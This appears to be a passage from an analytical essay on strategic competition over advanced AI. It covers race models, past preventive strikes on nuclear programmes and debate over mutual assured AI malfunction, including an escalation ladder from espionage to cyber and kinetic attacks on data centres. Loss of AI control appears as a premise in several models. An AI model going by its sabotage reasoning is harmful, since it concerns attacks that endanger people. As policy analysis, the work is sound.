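The damage stops affecting the threshold only when the rival is certain to deploy. Even when the rival is 90 per cent likely to deploy, a tenfold increase in *D* raises the threshold more than fivefold. This is consistent with Tan's discussion of monitoring. If a state can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can again weigh the full danger before acting. But a state that is behind might learn from the same monitoring that its rival is about to finish, and might then deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

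*D* also matters again when the two systems differ in safety. If a government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the threshold falls to (*I* − *D*(*π*ₒ − *π*ᵣ))/*π*ₒ, where *π*ₒ is the chance that its own system is safe and *π*ᵣ the chance that its rival's is. At 90 per cent against 85 per cent, the threshold is below zero, so the government would deploy a system worth nothing to it just to forestall the rival's. Both governments can believe at once that their own system is the safer one. With the two figures reversed, the threshold is 7.1, so a government that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival go first.

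Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. The first would require a developer to post a large deposit and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal 2*D* to make the developer weigh the harm to both sides. Tan concedes that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. In the equation, a developer loses the deposit only with probability 1 − *π*, whereas under the scheme anyone who deployed without a certificate would lose it. The model may therefore understate how much a given deposit would deter. A superpower would also have to consent to the scheme, since no authority could collect from it by force.

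The second proposal is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of it would raise the threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2. The loser would need about 48 per cent to stop the race from producing deployments that are bad for the two sides taken together. Once dominant, the winner could also break its promise to share.

Tan predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would do little to slow the race, because a higher estimate of *D* would not change the decision. This again requires *r* to be 100 per cent, and it also requires that the accident not change estimates of *π*. If an accident lowered both governments' estimates of the chance that their systems were safe from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, even Tan's original threshold would rise from 1.1 to 10. The present pace of AI investment does not show that governments are in the suicide region, because they would behave the same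 way if they thought the danger was slight.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which the danger depends on how fast countries go. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One will develop AGI first and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

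Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than *c*, both mutual restraint and a race are stable. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the threshold is *c* = 24.

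| A country's expected payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two motives for refusing to cooperate. Greed is the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and fear is the loss avoided by refusing to cooperate with a partner who also refuses. At *c* = 10, greed is worth 14 and fear 24. At *c* = 40, a country loses 16 by accelerating against a restrained rival, so it has no greed motive, but fear is still worth 24. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears *c* whether or not it holds back, so *c* cancels, as *D* does in Tan's model.

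When the danger is greater, a country needs less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. At *c* = 40, a country should accelerate only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will. At *c* = 240, the threshold is 90 per cent. The threshold never reaches 100 per cent, so a country that is certain its rival will accelerate always accelerates too.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racing country might add to the danger. Suppose the danger lowers each side's payoff by 10 if one country races and by 50 if both do. If both accelerate, each now gets 10, while a country that holds back against a racing rival gets 26. This is the game of chicken, in which each country wants to be the one that races but would give way if sure that the other would not. Each therefore has an incentive to commit early and visibly to racing, and if both do so,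 they get the worst outcome.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they believe others will. In their view, a state that tried to win would have to avoid war with other great powers, keep control of its AI and prevent the AI's controllers from seizing power at home. If it had an independent 70 per cent chance of achieving each, its chance of achieving all three would be only 34 per cent. On this argument, racing is a bad choice even for the likely winner, and states could avoid a race by verifying one another's restraint.

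That conclusion holds only if both governments understand the dangers. Suppose one government believes that *c* is 10 and the other believes it is 40. The first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will accelerate as well, because it prefers 20 to −4. Talk of a race can have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

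### When each game fits

Whether restraint is stable can depend on how near AGI seems. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI arrives in each round with some fixed probability and countries earn interim returns until it does. Suppose that *c* is 10, that each country must choose one pace and keep to it, and that each earns one unit more per round when both show restraint than it would by accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 7 per cent. Above that, the prize outweighs the interim returns and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. If accelerating alone earned more per round than mutual restraint, as it might for a company selling better products, restraint would fail from the start unless countries could detect a breach and punish it later.

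Root is less optimistic about repetition. The paper, also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Repeated play makes matters worse, as do preemptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. Sabotage can be dominant only if it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Under MAIM, by contrast, a government that shows restraint can expect its rivals to leave its project alone.

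| Game | When it fits | What would make restraint more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's crisis | An attacker can destroy most of the victim's means of retaliation | Protected forces and more time to decide |
| Suicide region | The rival will almost certainly deploy, and the first to do so takes nearly everything | Evidence that the rival cannot or will not deploy |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The gain from racing alone exceeds the added danger | A smaller prize for being first, or penalties for racing |
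| Chicken | Racing alone pays, but a second racer adds great danger | An agreement on who may go ahead |
| Trust dilemma | The added danger exceeds the gain from racing alone | Verification |

Because governments do not know the value of being first or the chance of disaster, they may not know which of these games they are in. Verification helps in most of them but cannot by itself resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that gains from racing will race even if it can see that its rival has stopped.

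Fear of an attack and fear of an early deployment can also reinforce each other. Consider again a leader with *V* = 5, *π* = 0.9, *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, for whom deploying now is worth −6.5. If it is confident that nobody else will deploy, it waits. Now suppose that a rival may sabotage its project while it waits, which would reduce the leader's payoff by 20, and that deploying would remove this risk. Deploying is then better if the chance of sabotage exceeds 32.5 per cent. The threats that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to restrain a leader could therefore lead it to deploy a system with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. To prevent this, the rival would have to convince the leader that its project will be safe from sabotage if it waits.

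## What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Since the 1940s governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The United States also considered attacking the Soviet Union and China, much larger rivals than those states, but attacked neither. Those decisions are the closest precedents for a contest between great powers over AI.

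### The Soviet Union, 1945–1950

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its planners knew that the monopoly would end. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how some officers and officials came to favour striking first. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could act before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for President Truman's attention and told him that the decision was political. Orvil Anderson, an air force general, went further and argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States. His argument would justify preventive war, whereas the board had mainly wanted to forestall a surprise attack. When he recommended such a war in a 1950 interview,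 the air force removed him from his post.

Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the public case, arguing that American superiority would never again be as great. The Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry however many more the United States had.

Gentile says preventive war never became policy because of the American ideal of not striking first and uncertainty about which Soviet actions would justify an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", though Gentile thinks Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs also raised military doubts. It found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind the war. Meanwhile, Soviet troops could have overrun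 much of Western Europe.

In 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* listed war as one of four courses open to the United States. It judged that American forces could probably deliver a powerful blow and make victory in a long war possible, but it favoured a rapid build-up instead. It added that the United States was not prepared even to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the expected shift in power was large, but so was the expected damage from war, and it was doubtful that an attack would be decisive.

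### China, 1960–1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. His national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the administration's discussion of an attack as just talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that officials went much further than talk.

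In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and replied that having the bomb would make China more restrained. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind, but on 31 July a senior defence official asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on China's nuclear facilities. The plan they completed in December required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack. Officials from the United States and Taiwan also discussed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down.

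Much of this planning took place before Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the first detailed analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change, in 1963. He concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. He expected Chinese leaders to stay cautious and keep their weapons mainly to deter an attack, because American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States.

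In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the options for attack. He judged that a sabotage team of 100 men from Taiwan could do great damage but not completely destroy a facility. Even a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the relevant sites.

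He was right to worry. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they suspected that a plant at Baotou contained the reactor to make it. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. Johnson believed that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was incomplete and might never work, but it had produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou untouched. As late as August, the intelligence agencies predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one on 16 October.

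On 15 September President Johnson had approved his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack alone and unprovoked. They left open an attack if war broke out for other reasons, as well as joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador rebuffed Bundy when he raised this ten days later. Burr and Richelson think that Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China mattered most. He was also running for re-election on a promise of peace. The State Department's studies may have contributed to the decision by making a nuclear China seem tolerable, though it is unclear whether Johnson read more than summaries.

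The prediction that China would be cautious proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Officials were right, however, to worry that a Chinese bomb would encourage India to build its own. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, although it had other motives too.

### Attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel and the United States attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker states. In each case, their stated or evident aim was to stop the target from getting a nuclear weapon.

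| Target | Attack | Damage | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq | Israeli air raid, June 1981 | Reactor wrecked before it began operating | Disputed |
| Al Kibar, Syria | Israeli air raid, September 2007 | Reactor destroyed near completion | Apparently permanent |
| Natanz, Iran | Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From very little to about two years |
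| Several sites, Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Heavy damage to enrichment sites; fate of the uranium unknown | From a few months to about two years |
| Several sites, Iran | American and Israeli strikes from February 2026 | Further damage | Unknown |

France had supplied the Osirak reactor, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The United Nations Security Council condemned Israel's raid on the reactor. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate against Israel. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

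The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her evidence about the years before the raid. The Iraqi programme lacked direction, political support for a weapon was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to making one. Using the reactor for a weapon would have been hard to hide, and foreign suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel if they had caught Iraq producing plutonium illegally.

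Those who think the raid bought time note that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, because losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. But the raid caused a delay only if Iraq would otherwise have used the reactor for weapons. The secret programme ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed, neither of which Israel could have counted on in 1981.

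An attack can delay a nuclear programme but make a bomb more likely in the long run. Suppose that, without an attack, a government has a 40 per cent chance of seeking a bomb and would need six years to build it. An attack raises the chance to 90 per cent but lengthens the work to ten years. After eight years, the chance that the government has a bomb is 40 per cent without the attack and zero with it. After twelve years, it is 40 per cent without the attack and 90 per cent with it. Whether the attack looks like a success therefore depends on when someone checks and whether anything else stops the programme in the meantime.

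Syria's programme did not revive in this way. American officials said in 2008 that North Korea had helped to build the reactor at Al Kibar. Syria denied that the site was a reactor and cleared it. Syria did not retaliate, and Israel made that restraint easier by not acknowledging the raid until 2018. As far as is publicly known, Syria never tried to replace the reactor. The programme had depended heavily on foreign help, and civil war broke out in 2011, so the raid alone does not explain why the programme ended.

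### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially acknowledged it. Iran replaced the damaged machines, and its total stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. The operation caused no open war, but it left Iran with the knowledge and materials to continue.

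In June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran openly. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, relays the sequence of events from a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran was not meeting its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

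Inspections partly resumed after an agreement in September. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA 2025). Later that month, Iran declared the agreement void after the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium.

President Trump said that the June strikes had "obliterated" the Iranian programme, but a preliminary American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. The June strikes were a limited attack on a few sites, but on 28 February 2026, eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked again and began a war against the Iranian government. Trump has said that the purpose was still to prevent an Iranian bomb. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), the opening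 strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but by mid-November there was still no settlement.

Most of the latest findings in the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 concern what the agency does not know. Before the first strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that they now cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. They have also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the 440.9-kilogram figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to a weapon, but this does not prove that it has.

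Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors were due to visit the following day, but they have never seen the plant. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in tunnels that the attackers later bombed, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed its location or condition.

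In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. This suggests that the strikes did lasting damage to known sites, but it is little evidence about hidden ones or about whether Iran still has usable uranium. Without access, nobody can tell whether the strikes have delayed an Iranian bomb by months or by many years.

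The attacks have also made inspection harder to restore. Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions have been met. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using inspections as legal cover for attack. Both rounds of strikes followed critical findings by the IAEA, so a government in Iran's position has reason to fear that what it tells inspectors will help an attacker. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* had warned that an attack may push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

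### Which programmes attract attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled a dataset of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested statistically whether governments do so when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular rival getting the bomb. They expected a government to feel more threatened if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests diverged. The results supported the theory.

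In the version Fuhrmann and Kreps published in 2010, the coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three times its standard error would be unlikely if there were no relationship. Another team later obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the pattern on new cases. The attacks since 2000 fit the pattern. Israel had fought wars against Syria and exchanged direct strikes with Iran in 2024, and both targets had autocratic governments.

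Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. This seems to conflict with the American decision about China, in which fear of a wider war was important. One explanation is that officials had come to see the threat as tolerable, so they were no longer willing to take large risks to remove it. Another is that such risks may deter governments from carrying out an attack far more than from considering one. The historical record shows that the United States seriously considered attacking China's programme but did not do so.

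The dataset also depends on what governments have revealed. It was 1988, a quarter of a century later, when historians first documented Kennedy's interest in attacking China. Governments with closed archives may have considered attacks that are missing from the dataset. Some of the attacks on nuclear facilities also took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in Norway during the Second World War. A government already at war risks much less by attacking a nuclear site than one that would start a war by doing so.

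### Programmes that never began

A government may decide against a nuclear programme because it expects to be attacked. Counts of attacks do not include these cases, because there is no reactor to bomb and often no public record of the decision.

Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and eight drop the idea for fear of attack. Rivals attack four of the remaining 12, and three of those four rebuild. Anyone who studied only the attacks would find that force failed three times out of four, and would miss the eight programmes that fear of attack stopped. The governments that went ahead were also the most determined, so attacks on them were especially likely to fail.

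Crediting deterrence with every programme that never began would be equally wrong, because many states never wanted nuclear weapons, could not afford them or relied on an ally's. Attackers also choose their targets. Israel struck Syria when a single raid could destroy the reactor, whereas the United States held back from attacking China partly because one raid could not destroy its programme. The record of completed attacks may therefore make force look more effective than it would be against a large, dispersed programme. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is greater.

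### What could carry over to AI

Several patterns in this record are not specific to nuclear weapons. Governments consider attacking more because they fear a particular rival than because of its technical progress alone. They may also misunderstand how the rival is pursuing its goal, as American analysts did when they looked for plutonium in China. Similarly, an AI developer could advance through better methods while its rivals were counting its chips. An attack can make the victim more determined and secretive, and one attack may lead to another, as in Iran.

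Inspecting an AI project can reassure rivals, but the IAEA's experience suggests that a developer may refuse inspection if the findings could be used to choose targets or justify an attack.

Other features of the nuclear record depend on how a bomb is made. A weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country without either must spend years building specialised plants to produce them. Inspectors can weigh the material and measure its enrichment. Destroying a programme's only reactor can leave it with nothing, as apparently happened in Syria. AI progress has no measure as clear as the step from 60 to 90 per cent enrichment. AI also needs scarce chips and large buildings, but the same chips have ordinary commercial uses, and an owner can copy model weights, unlike uranium, to another site.

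The balance of power between attacker and target may limit the comparison even more. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. China already had them in 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened action against its nuclear programme during fighting on their border but did not attack it. If the United States or China struck the other's AI projects, the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, a risk that none of the attacks described here carried.

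## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under it, nuclear powers would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, despite the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would wait while a rival approached superintelligence, because it would fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI. They also think a great power could stop such a rival, because frontier developers depend on large data centres that are hard to hide or protect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but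 doing so would take time and money that it needs for the race.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, in which each step is more severe than the one before:

1. espionage, to learn what the rival is building;
2. covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work;
3. overt cyberattack on data centres or their power supply;
4. kinetic attack, meaning physical attack with weapons such as missiles; and
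5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that starting with milder attacks gives the victim a chance to back down and lets the attacker, which cannot be sure how well sabotage works, find out whether it needs to escalate.

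Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default and requires no treaty, only that governments recognise their position. Their TIME article for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that MAIM "will become the default regime" as governments come to recognise it. This weaker claim is easier to defend. AI projects may well be vulnerable today, but vulnerability deters a government only if it expects somebody to exploit it. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, there are no visible threats or sabotage yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr sees no sign that either the United States or China believes a decisive moment is near.

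### Measures to keep sabotage limited

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to make sabotage less likely to lead to war. Each government should know how the other would escalate, so that it does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Developers should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments should allow some inspection, so that rivals can tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre serving ordinary customers. MIRI considers this last idea circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspection rights, but a government may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

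The most unusual measure is to leave AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues model this on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences. Each side stayed exposed to the other's missiles, so neither could expect to escape retaliation if it started a nuclear war.

The analogy has a serious flaw. The treaty left cities exposed, but a first strike was still futile because both superpowers kept nuclear forces that could survive it and retaliate. Leaving AI projects unprotected makes a first strike more effective, so Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence.

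In the IAPS paper on deterrence and superintelligence, Oscar Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals could watch a project closely and, if necessary, disable it without missiles. But a network that a foreign intelligence agency can enter may also be easier for criminals or terrorists to enter, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from both groups.

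### Will states do this, and should they?

MAIM is both a prediction that states will use sabotage to hold back bids for superintelligence and a recommendation that they prepare to do so. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the two. A defender of the proposal separates them in a comment on the article. The factual claim is that states can now cripple one another's AI projects and would have reason to do so if a rival got far ahead. The recommendation is that states keep those projects vulnerable even as technology and security change.

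The prediction could be right and the recommendation wrong, if states were bound to sabotage one another and the result was a disaster. It is also possible that threats would make everyone safer, as the recommendation assumes, but that governments would be too slow or too frightened to make them, in which case the prediction would be wrong.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the country that falls behind:

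1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

All three conditions are necessary. If China does not expect to lose its power, it has no reason to risk an attack. If it expects to lose power but dares not attack, or cannot do enough damage, the American project continues. If China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, the race continues despite the attacks or turns into a war.

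Delaney puts the chance of the first step at about 70 per cent, the second at about 60 per cent if the first holds, and the third at about 60 per cent if both earlier steps hold. These figures imply a chance of about 25 per cent that all three hold. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively but the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war.

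These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Delaney counts the second step as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and he describes the 25 per cent total as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least that long. But the first two steps would already produce that delay, and their combined chance is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that attacks cause the delay and the United States also gives up its bid. It leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States never races because it expects to be attacked.

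The last two steps also affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But an American president could back down more easily if China offered to limit its own AI in return, and Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably be willing to. The president could also present the slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns.

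Delaney judges the recommendation by comparing a war, a negotiated slowdown and an unopposed American race. Suppose that, with AI under control, a future led by the United States is worth 100 and one shared with China is worth 80, while nuclear war is worth 10 and losing control of AI is worth 0. If racing gives a 50 per cent chance of keeping control, it is worth 50. If a slowdown raises that chance to 80 per cent, it is worth 64 (80 per cent of 80). MAIM is then better than racing only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war, rather than to a slowdown, is below about 26 per cent. If racing gave only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control, MAIM would be better at any chance of war below about 81 per cent. People who agree about how governments will behave can therefore disagree about whether to encourage MAIM, because they differ on how likely racing is to keep AI under control.

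### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a secure second strike. MAIM differs from MAD in most respects.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, and to go further if it persists |
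| Against what act? | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When would it act? | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Does the threat survive a first blow? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Yes, if the blow is sabotage of its own project; perhaps not, if the rival completes superintelligence |
| How long must the threat work? | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify one another's restraint |

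A government can still sabotage its rival's data centres after its own have been sabotaged. But Mazarr objects that the rival may be able to block attacks if it completes a superintelligence before being hit, which gives it a reason to hurry.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work:

- a clear red line;
- attacks that the victim can see coming;
- an attacker that the victim can identify;
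- forces that survive a first strike;
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed;
- weapons that stay under human control; and
- a shared understanding of the situation.

They find that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visible warning, reliable identification and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage is supposed to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, so the saboteur does not need forces that can survive a nuclear attack, and the victim does not need to know who did it. They are right about the forces, but anonymity is more of a problem because they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. A developer that blames a software fault for a failed training run will not get that message, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that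 country.

Several of the other conditions matter for any threat. Sabotage has to work, and the saboteur has to recognise a dangerous project in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that recognising one in time is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

### Deterrence or a plan for preventive attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Both are preventive rather than preemptive. The comparison is also awkward for a theory of deterrence, because the United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment sites after failing to deter it from enriching uranium.

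A government that plans a preventive attack can still deter its rival if the rival can avoid the attack by holding back. If the government would attack any sufficiently capable rival, even one that held back, the rival would have no reason to do so. MAIM therefore depends on both a threat of sabotage and a promise to leave less dangerous projects alone.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would deter a rival even if the rival believed it. A government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

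Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a government and that the project costs 5. Sabotage either stops the project for good or has no effect, and a government whose project succeeds escapes punishment. The table shows how likely sabotage must be to work for the government to do better by not pursuing the project.

| Value of the AI it keeps if it holds back | Further punishment if sabotage works | Chance of success needed to deter |
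|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 20 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 100 | 47.5% |
| 20 | 100 | 37.5% |

The first row is the situation that Rehman and colleagues describe. Sabotage alone is a form of deterrence by denial, and when the prize is this large, denial must be almost certain to work. MIRI doubts that sabotage could be that reliable, because developers can recover from most attacks after a delay. In tabletop exercises that its author had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. This is weak evidence, since the results depend on what the organisers and players assume about sabotage.

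If a government cannot be nearly certain that sabotage will work, it could add punishment, as in the last two rows. MIRI warns that this would make MAIM much more dangerous, because the punishment would fall on assets unrelated to AI or lead to general hostilities.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that governments should threaten sabotage only in response to especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research. A rival could then give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI industry, as in the second row. This is a good answer to the claim that a rival loses as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. The proposal still requires sabotage that usually works and agreement between rivals on which research is too risky.

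They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences. Sabotage would slow the rival down, protecting its projects would use up its resources, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But slowing a rival that ignores the threat is a benefit of preventive attack, not of deterrence. The rival's behaviour may also reveal less than they suppose, since a government that had suffered repeated sabotage might protect its data centres even if it did not plan to dominate anyone.

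### Would a government carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the victim could deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while protecting those projects and hiding their progress.

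Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without being precise or extreme. A government can begin with minor sabotage and escalate step by step to show that it is serious. As an example of a vague threat that works, they note that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that nobody has tested exactly where the line is.

That example supports Wildeford and Delaney more. If the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept rivals from bringing down the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking data centres and the power stations that supply them. Starting with minor sabotage makes the first steps more believable, since states already spy on and hack one another, but the steps a government would be most willing to take are also the least likely to stop a well-funded project. Delaney adds that China apparently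 cannot launch its long-range missiles in a way that shows Americans they are not nuclear, so even a conventional strike on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons because there are so many AI-related targets. Mazarr puts the number in the hundreds. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that frontier AI is concentrated and poorly defended, and that a powerful state could easily interrupt its supply of chips. The two sides are partly assessing different tasks. Stopping one training run might require attacking only a few sites, but preventing a large country from starting again would require attacking far more. The second task is the relevant one if the aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than delay it by some months.

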